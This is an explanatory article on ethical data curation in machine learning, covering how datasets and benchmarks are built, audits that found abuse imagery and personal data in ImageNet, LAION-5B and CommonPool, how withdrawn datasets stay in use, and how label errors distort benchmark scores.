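# Ethical data curation for machine learning: known faults, codes of conduct and review

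## What a machine-learning dataset is and why some researchers want curators for it

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as texts or photographs, that developers use to train or test a model. Programmers write the rules for most software, but a machine-learning program adjusts its own internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs match the examples. What the model can do and where it fails therefore depend a great deal on which examples people choose. Ethical data curation aims to make choosing them an accountable job, with a stated purpose, written duties and outside review. Its advocates borrow from archives, whose staff decide which records to keep, and from the ethics committees that vet research on people before it starts.

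### How people make a dataset

Ciston (2025), in a field guide for people new to datasets, calls one item an instance and the answer that goes with it a label. For example, a photograph of a dog is an instance, and the word "dog" is its label. Developers split the collection into three parts, which Ciston explains by comparing the model to a student. The training data are the study guide, the validation data are practice tests that developers give while they are still adjusting the model, and the testing data are the final exam, which must be new to the model.

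A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule that many teams use to compare models. Unlike training data, it has to provide a meaningful measure of how well a model performs. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) separates the task, meaning the mapping from inputs to outputs that people care about (such as speech to transcript), from the dataset, which only supplies examples of that mapping. A high score is meaningful if the examples resemble what the system will meet in use, or if success on them depends on an ability that carries over to other situations. A good test can expose a model made worse by poor training data, but everybody who reads the ranking will miss the model's faults if the benchmark itself is poor.

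*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fairly typical steps used to build DataComp CommonPool, a very large image collection from April 2023. Its makers began with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that scrapes the web, copying pages automatically and in bulk, and archives them. From snapshots covering 2014 to 2022, they took the addresses of images and the short descriptions that websites attach for blind users, which became the captions. They managed to download 16.8 billion images. Automatic filters removed sexual and toxic material, a face detector marked faces for blurring, and a last pass removed images that also appear in the tests used to evaluate models. This left 12.8 billion pairs of image and caption. The makers released only a table of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants the dataset has to run a script that scrapes the images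 from the web again.

Text goes through much the same process. For the language model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules about length, symbols, spam and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and three rounds of removing duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion. A person reading one document a second without stopping would need about 300 years to read those. Classifiers sorted them into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the developers trained many small models on different mixtures to work out how much of each to use.

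Human judgement is easiest to see in labelling. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs that shaped much of computer vision, crowdworkers (people who earn a fee per task on an online platform) looked at an image and said whether a given object was in it. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 30 dataset makers, one of whom had found that local experts label their region's architecture much better than outsiders do. Zhao and colleagues also include planning and maintenance in the process. Before anyone gathers data, somebody has to decide what the dataset is for and which categories it will use. After release, somebody has to maintain it, because links break and a balanced collection can become lopsided as items vanish.

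Other people then reuse the dataset. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose training text, about 450 billion tokens (word fragments), comes from four earlier public datasets, one of which is itself a blend of three others. The team added three light filters and otherwise relied on the earlier makers' quality checks. This sensibly saves work, but it also means that one group's choices end up in models whose developers never reviewed them.

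The original makers also don't control what others use their datasets for. CommonPool's makers meant it for academic research, but Hong and colleagues point out that the licence on the address table allows commercial use, and users have downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. CommonPool's predecessor, LAION-5B, came with a warning against using it in finished products without careful investigation. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, three popular image generators, trained them on parts of LAION-5B.

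Hong and colleagues count eleven separate roles in this chain, from the person in the photograph, the photographer and the website's owner, through whoever compiles and hosts the dataset, to the person about whom a model eventually makes a decision. The case for curators begins with exchanges in which responsibility gets lost among these roles. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the files was responsible, since LAION stored only links. The reply was accurate about where the files were, but it left the patient to get the website to remove them.

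### Two meanings of "data curation"

Most engineers who speak of data curation mean something narrower than looking after a collection. The "data-curation pipeline" in *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another language model, consists of extracting text, filtering it, stripping out personal information and removing duplicates. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, give this sense an exact form. Take a pool of candidate data D and a limit B on how many examples one may use. A policy π picks a subset π(D) no larger than B. A fixed procedure T trains a fixed starting model M₀ on that subset, and a fixed set of tests E grades the outcome, so the policy's score is

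S(π) = E(T(M₀, π(D))).

Curating well means making S as large as possible. Software can already do a good part of this. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code chose 10,000 examples out of 665,000 and recovered 59% of the improvement that the full collection gives, compared with 54% and 52% for two published methods designed by people. The rules of the exercise cover file format, size and the leaking of test questions, but not whether the people in the pictures agreed to be included.

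Archivists and librarians use "curation" to mean stewardship. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) adopts a standard model from the Digital Curation Centre, in which curators plan a collection, create or receive material, appraise it, take it in, preserve it, store it, give access to it and transform it for new uses. A written policy governs each step and names who is responsible for it. Appraisal, the decision whether material is worth collecting and keeping, is the step with no real counterpart in machine learning. Appraisers weigh risk, cost and legal limits as well as value, and set a date to review the material. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that papers introducing machine-learning datasets tend to present size as an achievement.

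The two senses overlap more than their definitions suggest. While removing personal information from 156 million academic PDFs, the *Olmo 3* developers found that they could not simply delete every document that links a name to an employer, because conference papers do that as well as bank statements. They settled on asking whether a document of that type is meant for the public, which is a question an archivist would ask. Engineering steps can also have social effects. One of the dataset makers whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed said that ordinary quality filters throw away African-American vernacular, so a step that looks purely technical determines whose English a model learns. Decisions in the first sense have to satisfy a test score, while those in the second have to satisfy a stated purpose and the people affected.

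"Curator" also has more than one meaning. Hong and colleagues use it for anyone who compiles a dataset. In the proposals for codes and ethical review, it refers to someone whose job is to look after the dataset and who is accountable for the choices made.

### Codes of conduct and ethics committees

A code of conduct is a written list of the duties that members of a profession or community owe, with or without penalties for breaking them. Archivists have several such codes. According to *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020), the Society of American Archivists asks members in its code to promote access, be open about their decisions, select material responsibly and keep records for later generations. In many archival organisations, a panel hears complaints case by case, and a member who breaks the code can lose membership. Jo and Gebru admit that archives have no foolproof way to enforce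 these codes. Enforcement is harder still in machine learning, because the threat of expulsion means little to people who belong to no professional body.

An ethics committee reviews research on people before it begins and can stop it from going ahead. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB; many other countries have research ethics committees. The idea grew out of the response to experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. After the Second World War, a court at Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them physicians, over these experiments, and the trial led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The code's central requirement, according to *Institutional review boards*, is voluntary participation. No country ever made the code law, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*, and review by committee developed separately and piecemeal. *¿Esperamos demasiado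 de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?* (Homedes and Ugalde, 2025) recounts that the US National Institutes of Health began to require a panel's approval for its own clinical research in 1953, and that the Public Health Service extended the requirement in 1966.

Written rules did not stop the abuses. Also in 1966, Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an account of ethical failings in 22 studies by respected investigators. The worst American case was still under way. From 1932 to 1972 the Public Health Service watched untreated syphilis progress in about 400 poor Black men in Alabama. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* records that the men did not know they were research subjects, that most who came to the clinic believed they were being treated for "bad blood", and that the researchers withheld penicillin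 once it became available in the late 1940s. By the time the study ended, the service had been asking others for ethical review for six years. Behavioural research had scandals of a different kind. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys noted the number plates of men who met for sex in public toilets, traced their addresses, and later interviewed some of them at home without saying how he had found them.

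Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. Since then, studies funded by the federal health department have needed both voluntary consent and approval by an institutional review board (IRB), according to *Effects on Research*, a history page from the CDC, the US public health agency. The act also created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, which sets out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. In 1991, sixteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation known as the Common Rule.

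All of this assumes a researcher who deals with people, but someone who scrapes a billion photographs meets no one. Whether a committee has authority over that work depends on the legal definition of a human subject. A committee that does review it may still not be equipped to do so. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that review boards are generally not set up for wider questions about fair use of people's data, such as intellectual property.

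### From complaint to law

The first complaints were about the lack of rules. "If it is available to us, we ingest it," one data scientist told interviewers in 2019. MS-Celeb-1M, the largest public training set for face recognition in 2016, contained faces collected without consent. Its makers withdrew it, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the case "particularly egregious". One early response was *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked dataset makers to publish answers to a standard set of questions, including whether the people in the data knew about the collection, whether they consented, and what the crowdworkers earned.

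By January 2020, Gebru and her co-author Eun Seo Jo thought documentation dealt with only part of the problem. They wanted a new specialism within machine learning, modelled on archives and with full-time staff. Their proposal covers only sociocultural data, meaning data about people and their lives, and they concede that several layers of review would add cost and delay.

Over the next two years, researchers documented more problems with datasets. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen had already found racial slurs among ImageNet's labels for people, and in 2020 an audit by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane led the makers of another image collection, Tiny Images, to withdraw it. Paullada and colleagues collected such findings and asked the field for more caution about data in general. Emily Bender and co-authors warned of "documentation debt", the backlog that builds up when developers train on undocumented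 text. Susan Leavy and colleagues, who drew on feminist and critical race theory, wanted curators to ask whose voices and whose labour a dataset contains. These groups agree more about the problems than about the solution. Auditors can do a lot of good without a new profession, and Leavy's questions apply to anyone who works on a dataset.

Ciston's field guide, first published in 2023, lists questions to ask at each stage of a dataset's life. Ciston adds that not building the system is always an option. Bhardwaj and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, want peer review to include standards for data curation. Zhao and colleagues interviewed people who had tried to make fair datasets about the obstacles they faced, and concluded that overcoming these requires changes across the field as well as better individual habits. One interviewee doubted that anyone would train on a fair dataset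 unless it was very large, which is probably the most serious practical objection to careful collection. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) makes "ethical data stewardship" the first stage of a project, before any training. This stage includes checking consent, filling in a datasheet and flagging, for instance, any language that makes up less than 2% of a multilingual collection.

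Lawyers and legislators outside the field have also addressed the problem. Hong and colleagues want privacy law to stop treating anything on the open web as free to take. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office published a report on training with copyrighted works, and since that August the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law aims to let consumers compare systems and judge how far to trust them. It does not require developers to employ a curator or submit datasets for review. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI responded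 with a short summary touching on each of the statute's twelve categories, while Anthropic posted a more structured document. Goodwin adds that many other developers seem to have been waiting to see what the leading companies would do, and will probably base their own disclosures on these two.

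## Checking an existing dataset, and what happens when faults are reported

A team that needs data has to decide early whether to collect its own or reuse a published dataset. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), Ciston advises reusers to ask where a dataset came from and to consider that its makers may have withdrawn it. Reusers should also look for consent problems beyond those the makers listed, because a new use can create problems that the original use did not.

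The makers' documentation is the natural place to start checking a dataset, but it can't answer every question. Hong and colleagues note that CommonPool's makers wrote that the collection was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. A careful team reading that sentence still wouldn't know how much there was, of what kind, or whether the automatic face blurring had worked. Finding out requires examining the data, but 12.8 billion images are too many to examine one by one.

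### What a random sample can rule out

The simplest check is to draw some items at random and read them. Suppose a team reads 3,000 documents out of 8 million and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the whole collection is faulty, the chance that n random draws include no faulty item is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

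because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. With n = 3,000 the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The clean sample is therefore still compatible with about 8,000 faulty documents among the 8 million. The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every fault they meet. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 16,000.

Whether reading a random sample is good enough depends on the fault. Garbled text in one document in a thousand hardly matters, but 8,000 hospital records would. For the rarest and worst material, random reading is close to useless. LAION removed 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material from an index of about 5.8 billion. At that rate, a person would have to open about 7.8 million random links for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

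### Searching for rare faults

Auditors looking for rare faults use software to search the collection, then check what it flags. The number of faults they confirm is a minimum, because nobody knows how many the software missed. A random sample in which no faults are found instead puts an upper limit on the number in the collection.

*Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) audited the most widely used part of ImageNet in this way. That part has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The auditors first ran face-analysis models to count the people in it. One model counted 101,070 people in 83,436 images and another counted 132,201, which suggests that such tools give only rough counts. A nudity classifier then scored the images, and five classes stood out: bikinis, brassieres, miniskirts and two kinds of swimsuit. Searching these by hand, the auditors confirmed 62 images that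 were pornographic, showed exposed genitals, or were voyeuristic photographs of women, taken up their skirts or secretly on beaches. This is a tiny fraction of the dataset, but it is a minimum count, because the scores directed the search to only five classes and the auditors could easily have missed voyeuristic photographs in the others.

Tiny Images contained nearly 80 million thumbnail pictures, gathered automatically using nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, as labels. WordNet contains slurs, so the collection did too. To find them, Prabhu and Birhane needed only to look up offensive nouns and count the images under each. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), nobody had audited the collection before.

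The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it as soon as the audit appeared. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their explanation that, with so many images, each only 32 pixels square, it is "difficult for people to visually recognize its content". The dataset was therefore too large to check or repair. ImageNet's makers chose to repair their dataset. According to *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022), in 2019, after Crawford and Paglen's critique, the ImageNet team judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories for people potentially offensive and removed more than 600,000 images. In 2021 the team blurred the faces of people who appear incidentally in the remaining pictures.

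Checking a dataset for child sexual abuse material needs a method that doesn't involve anyone browsing the data. In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studies online abuse, began searching LAION-5B, the index of image links used to build several image generators. According to the AI Incident Database, the tip came from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a link whose Spanish caption seemed to describe the exploitation of a child.

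Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from images already confirmed as abuse. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used two kinds. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, whereas a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches a resized or lightly altered copy. Thiel also used classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches, which retrieve the images most similar to a known match. In one segment of the index, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, PhotoDNA found 27 matches, and searching for images similar to those 27 returned 2,773 results to examine.

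The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the abuse material themselves. They sent the addresses to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them externally validated.

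This method also misses images that nobody has reported, because they have no fingerprint on any list, and images behind dead links, because software cannot fetch them. Fortune (2023) adds that the Stanford team scanned only LAION's data, so other public datasets may contain similar images.

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. It had filtered the original for such material before release, and concedes that filters alone are not reliable enough (LAION, 2024). To clean the dataset, LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and another set from Thiel. It compared these with hashes it had computed for its images in early 2023, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. The comparison produced the 2,236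 matches, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. LAION also removed entries that scored high for unsafe content and had suspicious captions, and the stricter of the two new versions leaves out 176 million entries, about 3% of the original.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes talk of "many thousands" of such links, but the figure is better read as the number of known images removed. LAION is right that many of the matched links were probably dead by then. But the count covers only material already known to LAION's partners, and the types of hash that LAION used match only identical files. Thiel had found new candidates in the same dataset that outside parties then verified, so the existing lists evidently did not cover all of the material.

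### Estimating how common a fault is

In their 2025 audit of personal data in CommonPool, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million entries), searched it with software, and checked by hand what the software flagged. Because the sample was random, they could multiply their counts by a thousand to estimate totals for the whole dataset, with a margin of error.

The auditors' count of résumés shows how much labour this takes. Software read the text inside each image, and a search of that text for words such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae" produced 3,770 hits, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The auditors threw out illegible and obviously fake documents, leaving 805. They then looked up each person and kept a résumé only if a LinkedIn profile or news story under the same name shared at least three details with it, such as a job title, a city and a graduation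 year. That left 168, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the whole dataset. The auditors report the lower figure, which still excludes anyone without a public profile. A search of the captions found around 14,000 more possible résumés in the sample, too many to check by hand.

For text, they used Microsoft's Presidio, a program that looks for personal details. It flagged random strings of digits as identity or account numbers, so they counted only matches that a person had confirmed. They still found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. A résumé might also give the writer's disability status or their children's birth dates.

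Hong and colleagues tested CommonPool's face blurring, which had relied on a detector called SCRFD, with a second detector. They ran Amazon's Rekognition on 100,000 random images and examined the 1,445 in which Rekognition detected a face and SCRFD did not. Of these, 854 showed real human faces, 357 were drawings or cartoons, and 234 were false alarms. Scaling up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the faces are small and probably hard to recognise, though some are sharp. The estimate excludes any face that both detectors missed.

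Comparing two imperfect detectors takes little effort, and any team could do it before reusing a dataset. The comparison cannot give the true number of faces, but it can show that a safeguard misses some. Here, 1,445 hand-labelled images, an afternoon's work, were enough to show that the safeguard had missed about a hundred million faces.

The audit also found that personal data can be difficult to remove. By April 2025, 21.4% of the image links in the sample no longer worked, and in about a fifth of those cases the website was refusing access. CommonPool's table still contained the captions of the missing images, including any names in them. One working link led to a military document that showed a social security number. The auditors traced the document to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had picked it up from a different site that held a copy, so deleting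 the original post would not have affected CommonPool's link.

### Use after withdrawal

Whole datasets can also stay in use after their makers take them down. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied two that were taken down in April 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's face collection, and DukeMTMC, video of people on Duke University's campus, whose makers had broken ethics-board rules. They gathered papers that cited either dataset or anything built from it, and read about a fifth of them to see which had used the data. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample is typical, the totals for 2020 would be roughly 270 and 365.

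Some of that work must have been under way before April 2019, since papers take months to write and publish. The study shows that use continued at a considerable rate, but not that the withdrawals had no effect, because nobody can say how much use there would have been without them. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after the takedown, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences.

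Copies partly explain the continued use of withdrawn datasets. Luccioni and colleagues found that someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, less than two months after Microsoft removed it. But most of the continued use was through derivatives, which are new datasets and models that other people made from the originals. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the two withdrawn datasets and a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was still available. Of these, 21 made a new application possible. For example, one added face masks to the photographs so that developers could work on recognising masked people. Seven added labels such as race, gender and "attractiveness". Six were types of face-recognition model trained on MS-Celeb-1M and shared ready to use. A researcher might download one of these without learning that Microsoft had withdrawn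 MS-Celeb-1M.

MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of 21 code repositories that offered models trained on it had released them under licences permitting commercial use. Peng and colleagues also collected online discussions, which they describe as anecdotal evidence, about whether such restrictions extend to trained models. One participant wrote that more or less everyone assumes they don't, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did". By then the licence was hard to consult, since Microsoft had removed it along with the website.

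Poor communication may have made things worse. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had taken down MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's makers apologised in the student newspaper, while the dataset's page stopped loading. Luccioni and colleagues reviewed six withdrawn or partly withdrawn datasets and found that only the makers of Tiny Images had publicly asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Despite this request, Tiny Images kept circulating. So did CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets drawn from it, which nobody systematically re-examined when Tiny Images was withdrawn.

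### How to withdraw a dataset properly

When a fault is reported, the dataset's makers first have to decide whether to withdraw all of it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) describes withdrawal as a scale from an update, which replaces the faulty parts and keeps the sound ones, to complete removal. ImageNet and LAION-5B were updated, while Tiny Images was removed. An update makes sense when the makers can locate the fault. If they can't, or if the dataset's purpose is the problem, an update would achieve little.

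For the withdrawal itself, Luccioni and colleagues propose a public report in six parts, a permanent identifier for each dataset, and a central register. With some additions from Peng and colleagues, the steps come to this:

1. Publish the reasons, including who is at risk and how. The makers may have to be vague where details would lead people to victims or expose the makers to a lawsuit.
2. Tell people in so many words to stop using the data, and say whether this covers derived datasets and trained models.
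3. Close off access, write to everyone known to have downloaded the data, and ask other sites that host copies to put a notice in their place.
4. Set a timetable, and name a person to whom users can appeal. If the data are doing serious harm, the makers should remove them first and hear appeals afterwards.
5. Keep the dataset's page, licence and documentation online at a permanent address, so that anyone who comes across a copy can find out what happened.
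6. Decide who may still see the data, for instance historians or a court, and keep a sealed copy for them where the law allows it.
7. Enter the withdrawal in a shared register, and have conferences ask authors to confirm that they have not used anything listed there.

Luccioni and colleagues work through an invented case in which a laboratory has scraped six million faces to train software to recognise emotions. The laboratory required a university email address to download the dataset and kept the addresses, so it can write to everyone who downloaded it. It also gives an outside repository 30 days to delete its copy. Most of the plan depends on having those addresses. The makers of a dataset that anyone can download anonymously cannot contact its users, which is a reason to keep a register of users from the start.

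Step 6 addresses Crawford and Paglen's concern about disappearing datasets. If a system in everyday use was trained on a dataset, people need a way to study that dataset after it is gone. A sealed copy makes this possible, though deletion is the only acceptable course for child abuse material.

People who hold an old copy of LAION's dataset can remove the 2,236 bad links by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B and deleting every entry missing from the new version. This relies on holders to act, but publishing a list of the links would have amounted to a directory of abuse material. The comparison doesn't identify the illegal links, because tens of millions of entries are missing and nearly all of them are harmless.

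Some datasets have no makers left to withdraw them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* proposes letting government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups do it instead, using the same kind of report but with extra openness because these groups have their own motives. This seems sensible, since otherwise no one with standing could withdraw an abandoned dataset. An outside body would still need some influence over the dataset's users.

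That influence is the weak point of all these proposals. Peng and colleagues say they assume goodwill on the part of makers, conferences and researchers, and do not address callous or malicious users. A conference can reject a paper, but that does not affect a company that never submits one. Regulators have sometimes gone further. Luccioni and colleagues cite a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission found that a photo-storage company, Ever, had deceived its customers about training face recognition on their pictures. The company had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and also the models it had developed from users' pictures. Deleting the models matters most, because deleting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

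### Whether audits expose victims or punish openness

There are two serious objections to publishing audits at all. One is that they can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Prabhu and Birhane found that they could easily use a reverse image search engine to name people in the voyeuristic photographs, mostly women, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. Anyone who read the audit and found the pictures could do the same. They therefore told ImageNet's makers about the images and gave no further details of their location or number. Yet they also released a data file describing the images they had found by hand, so that others could build on the audit. It is hard to let outsiders verify a finding like this without showing them where to look.

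Later auditors have handled the problem better. The Stanford team worked from hashes and passed the addresses to child-protection organisations. Hong and colleagues kept their images on a secure server, rewrote the captions they printed, added false details, and checked that a web search for the published text did not lead back to the originals. With precautions like these, the risk to victims is probably much smaller than the risk of leaving the material where it is, at least when the dataset is already public and people have downloaded it millions of times.

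It is harder to settle when auditors should tell a dataset's maintainers about a fault. LAION complains that it learned of Thiel's report from Bloomberg, a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. People who find a security hole in software normally tell the maintainers first, and LAION argues that the delay left the links available for longer. The complaint is partly fair, even though the researchers had reported the addresses to organisations that could get the images removed at source. It is weaker because, according to 404 Media, LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such a problem in public chats as early as 2021. Still, warning LAION privately, with a short deadline, would have caused the auditors little difficulty.

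The other objection is that audits put organizations that publish their data at a disadvantage. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and LAION then lost the use of its main dataset for eight months. Companies that keep their training data secret had no such interruption. Prabhu and Birhane pointed to the same imbalance in 2020, when researchers were publishing celebrated results based on JFT-300M, a private collection of more than 300 million images that outsiders knew almost nothing about. The auditors could examine only Open Images, which they describe as its open counterpart. They found photographs of children in it that had been taken from Flickr without consent, and suspected that JFT-300M had the same problem.

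Hong and colleagues accept that audits like theirs may make developers more secretive, but reply that developers are secretive already. This is a poor answer, because developers could become even more secretive. LAION gives a better answer, that openness worked as intended because it let an outsider find the fault and others help fix it. That is a good reason for the public to want open datasets, but it gives a company's lawyers no reason to publish one, and LAION's experience may well persuade them not to.

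Giving up audits of open data would protect nobody, so closed data must be opened to some inspection. It is technically easy for a company to check its own collection against the child-protection hash lists without showing the collection to anyone, and LAION urges every organisation that gathers data from the web to do so. The public would still have to take the company's word for the result. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), Stability AI, the firm behind Stable Diffusion, told Bloomberg that it had filtered LAION's data before training on them, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the filtered data. Peng and colleagues think it may take government policy to make companies disclose which datasets are in their products. Such disclosure, which California now requires in outline, would tell the public that a company had used LAION-5B, but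 it would not have revealed the illegal links, which Thiel could find only by searching the index itself.

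## Checking whether a benchmark measures what it claims

A benchmark's score may be a poor guide to the ability that people take it to measure, even if every item is lawful, harmless and well documented. Critics of benchmarks treat this as an ethical matter as well as a technical one, because scores affect many people who never see the test.

Scores influence what researchers work on. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, recall that chess was a favourite test of AI in the 1960s. Researchers concentrated on searching through long sequences of moves, which wins at chess, and neglected other problems and methods. Stanford University (2025) warns that a flawed test can also lead developers to put their resources into the weaker model. Companies use scores in advertising too. In 2021 Microsoft called its model's result on SuperGLUE,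 a set of English-language tasks, "an important milestone toward general AI". Baidu cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better.

People also use benchmark scores to support claims about safety and fairness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes that programming test as part of how the company judges whether its models can act dangerously on their own. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, finds that benchmarks are also becoming more prominent in regulation. When the claim is about fairness, an average score can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of the faces in a test belong to a group on which a system is right 99% of the time, and the other 10% to a group on which it is right 70% of the time. A buyer who sees only the overall score of 96.1% will not learn that the system is wrong on 30% of the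 faces in the smaller group.

Finally, the people in a benchmark may never have agreed to be included. DukeMTMC, the withdrawn campus video, was used to test software that tracks people across cameras. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) now tells reviewers to ask for an ethics review if they can't tell whether a dataset's makers respected consent.

### Claims broader than the test

In "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", Raji and colleagues object mainly to benchmarks presented as tests of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They think a benchmark can't cover all of "vision" or "language understanding", just as a museum can't contain everything, and that adding more tasks won't fix this.

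How a benchmark's makers chose its tasks and data can help show whether it measures what they claim. For GLUE, the language benchmark that preceded SuperGLUE, the makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licences and awkward file formats. The tasks are all in English and leave out pragmatics, which is how people understand what a speaker implies without saying it. ImageNet's makers wanted to map "the entire world of objects", but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

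A benchmark may not measure what it claims if its makers state no limits on the headline claim and can't explain why they chose these tasks over others. To check, a team can write the claim out in full, including the language, the setting and the people concerned, and then look for test items that cover each part. It should also break the score down by group and by type of item. The same percentage can mean different things on different tasks. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

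Raji and colleagues also argue that no dataset can measure general ability, which seems too strong. Every exam uses a finite set of questions, and a finite set can support a general conclusion if the examiners choose it systematically and the results predict performance elsewhere. GLUE's weakness was that its makers did not choose the tasks systematically. The problem is also easy to fix, since a team that can't get better data can always make a narrower claim.

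### Wrong answer keys

Even a well-scoped benchmark needs correct answer keys. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys. Model A gets 930 of the 950 sound items right and never matches the key on the faulty ones, so it scores 93.0%. Model B gets only 915 of the sound items right, but on 30 of the faulty items its wrong answer matches the key, so it scores (915 + 30)/1,000, or 94.5%. B ranks first, although A is more accurate on the sound items (97.9% versus 96.3%).

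In general, if a model gets s sound items right and matches w wrong keys on a test of n items, then

score = (s + w)/n,

and B overtakes A whenever w_B − w_A is greater than s_A − s_B. Here the two differences are 30 and 15. No model can match more wrong keys than there are, so a lead larger than the share of wrong keys (here five percentage points) can't be due to them alone. B's lead of 1.5 points can.

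A model may match a wrong label by luck, or because the same mistake is common in its training data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. They trained a model on part of the data, had it predict the labels of the rest, and flagged items where its confident prediction differed from the given label. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they checked only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

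The crowdworkers confirmed about half of the flagged items. Estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. For ImageNet the rate was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images. In a separate check, experts found problems in 16% of the ImageNet images that the software had not flagged, which would bring the true rate to about 20%.

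That larger figure should be read with care, because more than half of the problems in the unflagged images were pictures that showed two of the listed objects, so the given label was incomplete but not false. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clear replacement for the label. Among the 2,916 images, too, the crowdworkers agreed on a replacement for only 1,428.

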